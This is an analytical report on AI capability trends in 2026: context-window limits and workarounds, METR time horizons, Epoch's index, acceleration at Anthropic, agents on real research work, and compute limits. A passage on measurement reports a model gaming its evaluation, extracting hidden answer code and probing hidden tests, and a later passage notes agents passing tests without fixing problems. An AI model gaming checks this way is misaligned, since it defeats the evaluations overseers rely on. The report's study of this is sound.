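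Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary that the model updates after each token, so the ten-millionth token takes no more computation or memory than the tenth. But the summary can't preserve every detail of an ever longer text, so exact recall gets worse. Developers can combine the two methods, using ordinary attention in some layers and linear attention in the others. If three quarters of the layers in the 80-layer example used linear attention, the cache for a million tokens would shrink from 328 GB to about 82 GB, plus the small fixed summaries.

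Developers can use these methods to offer longer windows or to serve the same window at a lower price. The fall in the price of a million tokens suggests that they have mostly done the latter, though outsiders can't tell how much of the saving comes from changes to attention rather than better chips or smaller models.

### Working past the end of the window

Most long-running agents replace earlier work with a summary when the window fills up, a step developers call compaction. Replacing 900,000 tokens with a summary of 10,000 gives the agent room to work again but discards 99% of the text. OpenAI gives the example of a debugging session in which the summary leaves out why an earlier fix failed. The agent may then try the same fix again. Repeated compaction makes this worse, because each new summary is partly a summary of earlier summaries.

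With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alternative in Codex, its programming tool. The model keeps notes that carry over from one window to the next. It can also search the earlier windows, so it can still find a test result that it left out of its notes. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default.

Anthropic has taken a similar approach. Claude Fable 5 launched with a memory tool, compaction and a way to clear old tool results from the context window, according to ClaudeKit. Anthropic reports that the model stays focused across millions of tokens and improves its work by using its own notes. In the company's test, file-based memory helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8. A better model gets more out of the same tool because good notes depend on predicting what will be needed later.

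Developers also divide work among several agents, each with its own window. Ten agents that each read 100,000 tokens compare, in total, a tenth as many pairs of tokens as one agent that reads a million. They can work at the same time, and the main agent receives only their conclusions. In an example from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, the model built a map of travel times. On its own initiative, it started cheaper agents to collect data on train schedules, road speeds and more than 2,200 flight routes. OpenAI offers a trial version of this kind of delegation for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Gemini 4 Neon can coordinate agents that run on a smaller Gemini model.

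Dividing work among agents suits tasks whose parts are largely independent. If an error arises from how two distant parts of a program interact, two agents that each read one part may both report finding no errors. The agent that receives their reports hasn't read the code, so it can't easily notice the error.

A model that uses fewer tokens per task also gets more done before it needs any of these methods. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, which leaves more of the context window free.

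### A limit or a choice?

Google and OpenAI have both released leading models with shorter context windows than they had already offered, which suggests that the shorter windows were a choice. Google offered 2 million tokens on Gemini 2.0 Pro in February 2025 and 1 million on Gemini 2.5 Pro a month later. OpenAI offered a million-token window with GPT-4.1, then released the more capable GPT-5.2 with 400,000.

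Anthropic even offers different context windows for the same model. Developers, who pay for each token, can use a million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. But Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a limit of 500,000 for chats with those models on subscriptions, where a longer conversation brings in no extra money. The models can evidently accept more, but the company has decided that offering a longer window to subscribers isn't worth the cost.

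Agents have also taken on larger jobs even though context windows have stayed the same size. Models in AISI's hacking tests were still improving at 50 million tokens, and the Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 13 million each. Both figures are far more than a window holds. Google reports that Argon helped its Chrome team restructure tens of millions of lines of code, which would come to hundreds of millions of tokens, more than any advertised window could hold.

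Nobody has published a comparison of the same model on the same long job with windows of one million and ten million tokens. Agents might do such jobs better or more cheaply if they didn't have to rely on notes. The success of substitutes for longer windows shows that a million tokens is enough to make progress, but not how much a longer window would add.

There was also little reason to want a longer window until 2026. Gemini 3 Pro answered only a quarter of the MRCR questions correctly at a million tokens, so a window of 10 million would mostly have added text it couldn't use reliably. GPT-6 Astra has largely solved this problem, at least for retrieval. Cost is now the main obstacle, and developers have an incentive to go beyond a million tokens if customers will pay for it.

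The strongest case for much longer windows is that they could help models learn on the job. A model's parameters don't change while people use it, so what it learns in one task is lost unless it is saved for the next. Epoch AI suggests that a long enough window could address this by holding the model's past work. It adds that long inputs would also support more reinforcement learning, though longer training runs would slow research. In its view, both uses would need much better hardware and methods to be affordable.

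An agent that took in a million tokens every working day would accumulate about 250 million in a year, far more than today's windows can hold. In the 80-layer example, one agent's cache for that record would take 82 TB, which is all the memory of about a thousand H100 chips. At that length, the limit is technical as well as commercial, and developers will need either a much more compact form of attention or notes good enough to replace the full record.

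## Do capability measures show a slowdown or a speed-up?

Capability measures show a speed-up. Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons have both risen faster since 2024 than before, and Anthropic's internal scores have risen faster still since late 2025. The size of the speed-up is much less certain, partly because the newest models are nearly too capable for the tests to measure. It is also disputed whether the pace has changed for good or whether one unusually strong model made it look that way.

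### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability θ. Each question has a difficulty b and a slope a, which sets how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index built from mathematics tests:

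P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty is right 73% of the time, and a model four units above it is right 98%. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the real results. The ECI does the same with whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

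Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common. If GPT-4 and o1 both have scores on an easy benchmark, and o1 and a 2026 model both have scores on a hard one, GPT-4 can be compared with the 2026 model through o1. Each extra link makes the comparison less certain.

The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed two points on the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other score has a margin of error. Gemini 3 Pro's score is 154.0, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4, and GPT-4's is 125.8, with a range of 115 to 133. Anthropic's AECI also includes the company's internal benchmarks and unreleased models.

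Points on the ECI are equal in size only because its formula assumes a particular curve. Progress that is twice as fast on the ECI might therefore be more or less than twice as fast on another reasonable scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every measure of AI capability has this problem.

### The record since 2021

The table follows the best score on the index at selected dates. The last column is worked out from the scores and release dates.

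| Date | Best model | ECI | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | GLaM | 109.0 | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 13 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.3 | 1 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 22 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 15 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 27 |

The final score comes from Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) places those two models at the top of the index.

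Much of the acceleration that Epoch AI dated to April 2024 reflects how slow the preceding year was. GPT-4 held the record for nearly a year, and the record score rose by only 1.5 points in 13 months. The evidence for a plateau was stronger in April 2024 than it has been since, but the record rose 15 points over the next eight months.

From GLaM to GPT-4, the record score rose about as fast as it did in 2025, so the acceleration of 2024 could have been a return to an earlier pace. The old scores are too uncertain to settle this, since GLaM's true score could be anywhere from 89 to 116.

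The last row needs even more caution because it covers five months and rests on two scores. If each score were off by 2.5 points in opposite directions, the pace could be as low as 16 points a year or as high as 39.

### How METR turns test results into hours

METR's time horizon replaces the fitted difficulty of a question with something measured, the time a person needs for the task. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. METR then has each AI model try each task six times. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out, the last step is to fit a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time. One way to write that curve is:

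P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 4 hours and β equal to 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The ECI uses the same S-shaped curve, but its index points have no meaning outside the test, as hours do.

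METR's first results, in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised set of 228 tasks, up from 170, and fitted the trend again:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7x |
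| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

The best current estimate is 131 days, or a little over four months. In March 2026, METR corrected an error that affected its measurements, so the exact figures have changed.

Growth is faster when measured from a later starting date, which is consistent with acceleration. But a later start also leaves fewer models to measure, and only 11 record-setting models have results on the new tasks.

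The new tasks also made the trend steeper without any change in the models, because they lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for new ones. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the times for the others.

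METR has seen no sign that growth in time horizons is slowing, so an S-curve with a ceiling fits them poorly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, such as self-driving and computer use, though with weaker data. METR found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed widely between fields.

### The tasks ran out first

METR's range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.7 doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, that is 16 months of progress. An interval this wide is consistent with a model being either well ahead of the trend or well behind it.

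When a model fails on so few tasks, a handful of results on the longest ones decides where the curve crosses 50%.

METR now warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, at roughly 16 hours, already at that limit. METR's page then listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a time-horizon estimate. METR's chart, the best-known chart of AI progress, therefore provides little evidence about most of 2026.

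Cheating also makes capability harder to measure. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to uncover the hidden tests. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts.

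By September, METR (2026) was judging Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT contest. METR's next general update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how a saturated test can be mistaken for a plateau. Epoch AI launched this set of very hard mathematics problems in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the technology outlet QbitAI, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

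The formula for the index gives an idea of how misleading a chart of these scores will be. If all the problems were equally hard, with a slope of 1, the rise from 5% to 97.6% would be a gain of 6.6 units of ability in 14 months. Suppose models had always improved at exactly that rate and continued to do so:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| 14 months before launch | 0.007% |
| At launch | 5% |
| 14 months after launch | 97.6% |
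| 28 months after launch | 99.997% |

A benchmark score can look like failure, then a breakthrough, then stagnation, even when ability rises steadily. Because real problems vary in difficulty, the score rises more gradually in the middle of the curve, but the ends stay flat. An index that merges many benchmarks avoids this only as long as someone keeps adding harder ones.

### Which curve predicts best?

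Epoch AI tested for acceleration by checking how well eight kinds of curve predicted later data, since a flexible enough curve can fit any past data. It fitted each curve to the early part of each data series and measured how well it predicted the following six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the process until the end of the series. The curves ranged from a single straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

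Epoch AI compared how well different trends predicted four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. A single straight line from 2023 onward predicted the first three poorly. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

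The result held across several ways of preparing the data. One version filled in values for the days between record-setting models, because a company that releases models more often can otherwise seem to progress faster.

On each of the three measures, however, several upward-bending curves did about as well as the pair of lines. Two lines mean that the pace rose once, around the arrival of reasoning models, and then held steady, while a bending curve means that the pace was still rising. Epoch AI's test therefore gives strong evidence that progress sped up, but almost none about whether it was still speeding up when the results came out in April 2026.

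On WeirdML, a single straight line fit the results best, indicating no change in pace. This may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning (RL) on working under such limits. If so, progress may not have sped up as much outside programming and mathematics, which make up most of the other three measures. In those fields, a computer can check the answers and RL works best. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

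### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence of a further speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. METR worked with Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw scores for unreleased models, training compute figures and records of algorithmic progress, and interviewed about 15 key staff.

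METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Associated Press quotes METR as writing that Anthropic appeared to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as "between October 2023 and October 2025". METR also roughly judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks in general were improving about twice as fast as before, but said that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its team disagreed on some points.

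METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research. If Anthropic's pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier rate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the pace would have risen by only about a fifth. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

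Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, which METR calls very uncertain. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The staff surveys that remain public are poor evidence of a speed-up. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, when Anthropic employees were asked in February how much more productive Claude Opus 4.6 made them, the median answer was 2 times. In October, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Self-reported productivity thus rose sixfold while the measured pace of progress roughly doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October answers very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and because one employee's speed differs from the company's.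 An earlier METR study found that programmers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

According to ETV Bharat, the published text includes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The redactions therefore don't seem to have been meant to hide unfavorable findings about Anthropic's own statements.

METR named two reasons why the figure of 1.9 could be too high. AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, which may have improved more than others. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, and public scores suggest that for Anthropic it was:

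| ECI points per year | February 2024 to autumn 2025 | Autumn 2025 to November 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best public model | 12.5 | 24.8 | 2.0 |
| Best public model from any company | 14.8 | 21.7 | 1.5 |

These are simple calculations from the first and last scores in each period. Claude 3 Opus held the record in February 2024. By October 2025, Anthropic's best model was almost 4 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, and in November 2026 Anthropic had regained the lead. So part of Anthropic's doubling came from catching up. Progress at the frontier as a whole seems to have sped up by about half, which is still a large change and the opposite of a plateau.

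### A steeper slope or one jump?

Growth between two dates can't show whether models improved faster throughout or jumped once in between. Results from later models can, because they stay a constant distance above the old trend after a single jump but rise further above it if the rate of improvement has increased.

Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is the most obvious candidate for a jump. It scored 5.8 AECI points above the trend for Anthropic's earlier models, which had improved by about 13.6 points a year, so it was about five months ahead of that trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have used more compute than its trend implied, because Mythos was larger than the Opus models. In that case, the pace should drop back once compute returns to trend. The article also raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models more closely to its internal benchmarks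 than to public ones, which would exaggerate the jump.

The size explanation fits the smaller Claude Opus 4.7, which stayed on the old trend even though it came out after Mythos Preview.

The later internal models fit a single step less well, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concludes that they rule it out. METR's central estimate, 1.9 times the old rate, supports that conclusion. At that rate, Anthropic would have gained about 26 points between October 2025 and October 2026, compared with 13.6 on the old trend, and Mythos's 5.8-point jump would explain less than half of the extra 12. But at 1.5 times the old rate, the lower end of METR's interval, the extra gain is only about 7 points, and the same jump would explain nearly all of it.

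The public index shows no jump at Mythos. The record kept rising at about 15 points a year until June 2026, when Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, came out, and then rose faster between June and November. A jump for Anthropic need not be a jump for the field, since the company had been several points behind the record and Mythos may mostly have closed that gap. nostalgebraist explains the company's acceleration by saying that it scaled up reasoning training later than OpenAI did, which would also apply only to Anthropic.

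Models released in early 2027 will help to distinguish between the two accounts. On METR's central estimate, Anthropic was about 12 AECI points above its old trend in October 2026. Its best model in April 2027 will still be about 12 points above that trend if progress has returned to its old pace, or about 18 points above if the steeper slope has continued. That six-point difference is only slightly larger than the usual error in a single score, so it will take several models to show which account is right.

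## Does progress on tests carry over to real work?

Progress on tests does carry over to real work, but AI agents started from a much lower level there. At OpenAI, they complete 80% of tasks only when those tasks would take a person about 15 minutes, while test results suggest they should reach that rate on tasks that take about a working day. Success on real work was still rising quickly in late 2026, so usefulness had not levelled off. Success may be rising more slowly on real work than on tests, at least when the work has to be done reliably.

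Tests may measure the wrong kind of work. Lee points out that most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. In real work, tasks often depend on one another, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether a job was done well. Developers also train hardest on the kind of work that tests measure, so scores could keep rising after usefulness has stopped improving. Some Google employees doubted that Gemini 4 Argon's benchmark results matched what it could do, particularly in building websites and apps, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*.

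### The case against METR's chart

Much of this argument concerns METR's time-horizon chart. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the chart reveals almost nothing about whether AI can replace knowledge workers. METR's own researchers listed ways in which their tasks are easier than real jobs. A computer scores the tasks, the model works alone, a single mistake rarely ruins the work, and little in the environment changes unless the model changes it. METR scored the tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors. None of the models in its original 2025 study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Models have improved greatly since then, so the 30% figure is out of date, but Witkin has a good case that the messier half was the better guide to real work.

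Witkin also objects to how METR timed people. For the 97 tasks that make up most of the chart's useful range, METR had 286 successful attempts, or about three per task, mostly by engineers its staff knew professionally. It paid them by the hour, which Witkin thinks rewarded slow work. But METR also gave the fastest person a bonus, worth four hours' pay on a task that took four hours on average, so anyone who worked slowly risked losing it.

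Because the sample is small, the time horizons in the chart are less trustworthy than the rate at which they grow. If every human time were twice the true value, every model's time horizon would be too, but the doubling time wouldn't change. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error grew with the length of the task, which is possible because METR had to estimate the human time for most of its longest tasks. Witkin also found public solutions for about a third of the groups of tasks he could check, and models may have memorised some of these.

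In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the chart's 50% success threshold. Claude Mythos Preview had just reached a time horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success, but only four hours at 80%. Extending the curve through those two points gives about 50 minutes at 95% success and 10 minutes at 99%. A company that sends an agent's work straight to customers may need 95% or 99% success. Marcus adds that the chart covers only software, and that much of the recent gain probably came from tools such as code interpreters, not larger models. The source of the gain matters for predicting future gains, but not to someone who needs the work done. Marcus and Ernest Davis had argued in *The latest AI scaling graph* in 2025 that human working time is a poor measure of a task's difficulty for a machine.

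METR accepts many of these limits. Its two-hour tasks are ones that take two hours for someone new to the project, such as a contractor. An experienced employee could be much faster. METR doesn't think a model with a two-hour horizon can do everything a person can do in two hours, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also concedes, in its account of the January 2026 revision, that it had no rigid criteria for selecting tasks. METR found similar trends in other fields, but these support the chart's growth rate more than the specific horizon lengths it shows.

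In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Performance on some kinds of work kept rising exponentially, but models were weaker on work that needs judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because this is a first measurement, it can't show how fast judgment is improving.

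### Code that passes but doesn't work

SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known programming benchmarks, asks models to fix real problems in open-source projects. A fix counts as correct if it passes the project's automated tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) found that the people who maintain those projects would reject roughly half of the fixes that passed.

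The Decoder reports that four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They rejected between half and two thirds, depending on the model, according to LeadDev. Many of the rejected changes had faults that mattered to users, because the agent had satisfied the tests without solving the underlying problem. Others broke unrelated code or were badly written.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review human-written changes as a baseline. If they accepted 70% of those, for example, an AI model with a 35% acceptance rate would be rated half as good as the human baseline. METR's finding of roughly half includes this kind of correction.

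The agents could not revise their code after criticism, as human contributors normally can, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The study is strong evidence that test scores overstated the value of unreviewed code from that period. It is much weaker evidence about agents that can respond to a reviewer's feedback, or about the models of late 2026.

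If maintainers always accept half of the code that passes the tests, the share of usable code doubles when the test score doubles. For example, a rise in the score from 40% to 80% would raise usable code from 20% to 40%. According to daily.dev's summary, the quality maintainers saw may have improved more slowly than the scores did, but the evidence for this was weaker.

### What agents do inside OpenAI

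OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) is the most detailed published record of how agents perform on real work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to review researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The sample includes only work that researchers chose to give to an agent, which may be quite different from the rest of their work.

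OpenAI announced in the same post that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take four to eight hours.

The update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), reports that the success rate of agents working on their own doubled between March and October on tasks of two to four hours, and rose even faster on tasks of four to eight hours.

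In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam used the data from this update to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He estimated about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. For Google, which released similar data for a single period with Gemini 4 Argon, he estimated around nine minutes.

Naam compared these figures with estimates from benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, a gain of five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index goes with roughly one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Estimates made this way were about nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times the real figure, and about six hours at Google, 41 times the real figure.

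Part of the difference comes from the definition of human time. METR's times are for a newcomer, and an expert could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's classifier estimated times for an expert, that could reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. The nine-hour figure is also an extrapolation, but the four hours that METR measured for Mythos Preview is still 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

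Naam's more important claim is about growth. He reports that between June and October the 80% task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly than METR's trend implied, and more slowly than in AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. OpenAI's headline success rates allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. The last two rows of this table come from fitting METR's type of curve to the first two, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long:

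| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2x |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.7x |
| Task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6x |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3x |

The calculation supports Naam on the 80% length, which barely grew, but the 50% length doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 131 days METR gives for its tests. The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those it was fitted to. If success on the longer tasks in March had been 14% instead of 13%, the March figure would have been 9 minutes, and the 80% length would have nearly doubled.

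The two rows may differ because some failures have little to do with task length. A vague request or a broken tool can ruin a ten-minute job as easily as a long one. If a tenth of all requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the October curve, that alone cuts the 80% task length to about a third of its original value, while the 50% length falls much less. Better models can't do much about requests that make no sense. Naam tried to correct for such cases and says the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much.

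The overall success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. If monitoring made up 40% of the work and writing serving code made up the rest, overall success would be 47%. If monitoring fell to 20% and agents did as well as before on each type of task, overall success would be 36%.

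According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. Researchers may have learned which jobs suit an agent, which would exaggerate progress, or they may have trusted better agents with harder jobs, which would understate it.

### How useful is an agent that fails half the time?

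An agent that fails half the time can still be worth using if its failures are quick to spot. For example, a person might need 20 minutes to check the agent's work on a three-hour job, and have to redo the job from scratch if the agent failed. At 23% success, the agent saves 21 minutes on average. At 46% it saves 63 minutes, so doubling the success rate triples the time saved. If checking takes an hour, the agent wastes 19 minutes at the lower rate and saves 23 at the higher one. The time saved can therefore grow faster than the success rate, and an agent that used to waste time can start to save it while still being unreliable.

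Of 28 OpenAI researchers asked, 27 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer using a 2024 model, Infobae reports. In another survey, the typical researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep frontier coding agents for three months. These are opinions, but they come from heavy users who see the models' failures every day.

Researchers still credit people with most of the important ideas. For GPT-6 Astra's pretraining, they attributed every central idea they named to humans. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although AI is automating some parts of it. An agent can save researchers hours on individual tasks without speeding up the whole project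 by nearly as much, because the remaining work becomes the bottleneck.

### Paid freelance projects

The strongest evidence against a plateau in usefulness comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. Agents attempt freelance projects that clients had paid for, and their score is the share of projects where the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

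In May 2026, Marcus guessed that Mythos would score under 20% on the index, and perhaps under 10%. Fable 5.2, which came out six months later, scored 41.3%. That doesn't prove him wrong about Mythos, but he also expected the number of jobs that AI could fully replace to stay small "at least for now", and the score suggests that this changed quickly, at least for this kind of project.

The index only partly answers the original objection. Its projects are real, and an agent can't succeed just by passing an automatic test. But freelance work tends to be self-contained, because a client has to describe it well enough for a stranger to do it. An agent that can deliver such a project may still struggle in a job where much of the work is finding out what colleagues need. Fable 5.2 also fell short of the professional standard on more than half the projects.

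### A lower level or slower growth?

If AI performance on real work lagged behind test performance by a constant factor, it would reach each level later. Naam's 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 22 months at METR's rate, so a company that waited two years would see the tested performance in practice. If performance on real work also improves more slowly, the delay grows every year, and forecasts based on tests become increasingly inaccurate.

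The gap in level is well established. It appears in the maintainers' rejections, OpenAI's records and METR's judgment tasks, which were collected in very different ways. There is much less evidence for a gap in growth. OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index rose at 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to TechRadar. At that rate, by Naam's rule of five points per doubling, the 80% task length should have grown nearly fourfold between March and October. The rough calculation above gives 1.3x, or 1.9x with the small change to the March figure. Both are well below fourfold, so reliability on real work probably improved more slowly than test scores over those months.

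Results on the Remote Labor Index point the other way. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the odds of success on it rose 27-fold, from about 1 to 39 to about 7 to 10. On OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, the odds rose about threefold in seven months, equivalent to sixfold in a year. One reason for the difference may be that the freelance projects stay the same while OpenAI's researchers keep asking for harder things. Another may be that developers can prepare a model for a public benchmark but not for requests their colleagues haven't made yet.

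OpenAI could separate these explanations by saving a few hundred of its researchers' real requests, along with the code and data as they stood at the time, and giving the same set to every new model. People would have to judge the results, which is slow and expensive, but any change in the success rate would come from the agents, not the choice of tasks.

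## What could bring the growth to an end?

Money is the limit most likely to slow the growth of training compute before 2030. By then, a leading developer that kept quadrupling its compute would have to spend more each year than analysts expect all the big cloud companies combined to invest. Electric power and chips already restrict how fast developers can expand, while the supply of training text and the minimum duration of a training run are looser limits. Better training methods could keep capabilities rising after compute growth slows, and AI does a growing share of the work on those methods. Developers could also decide to slow down before they reach any of these limits.

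### The 2024 estimates for 2030

A study from 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, gives a starting point. If training compute kept growing 4x a year, the largest run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each limit would allow by then:

| Limit | Largest possible run in 2030, in FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 |
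|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 20 to 600 times |
| Power across many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 40 to 4,000 times |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 200 to 10,000 times |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 120 to 400,000 times |
| Minimum duration of a run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 6,000 to 200,000 times |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. In its 2025 follow-up for Google DeepMind, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI again found that scaling was likely to continue through 2030.

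Since then, the supply of power and chips has grown quickly, but known training runs have fallen behind the projection. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2024. At 4x growth a year from there, the largest run would have reached about 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, but the largest known run is still Grok 4, at half that. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, developers would now have to increase training compute about 4.5x a year.

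### Power

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100 chips. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needs up to 1,700 watts, so the run needed up to 27 megawatts. A run 5,000 times as large would need 135 gigawatts on the same hardware, more than a tenth of all the generating capacity in the United States. Epoch AI expected such a run to need about 6 gigawatts, lower by a factor of 24, because by 2030 chips would be about four times as efficient, a switch to 8-bit numbers would double that efficiency, and runs would last three times as long.

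The main obstacle is the time it takes to supply the power. Epoch AI estimated that the power supply for a training run in 2030 would cost about 40% as much as the chips, so a developer that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. A company can build a gas or solar plant in under two years, but new plants in the US were waiting five years on average for a grid connection, and transmission lines typically take about ten years.

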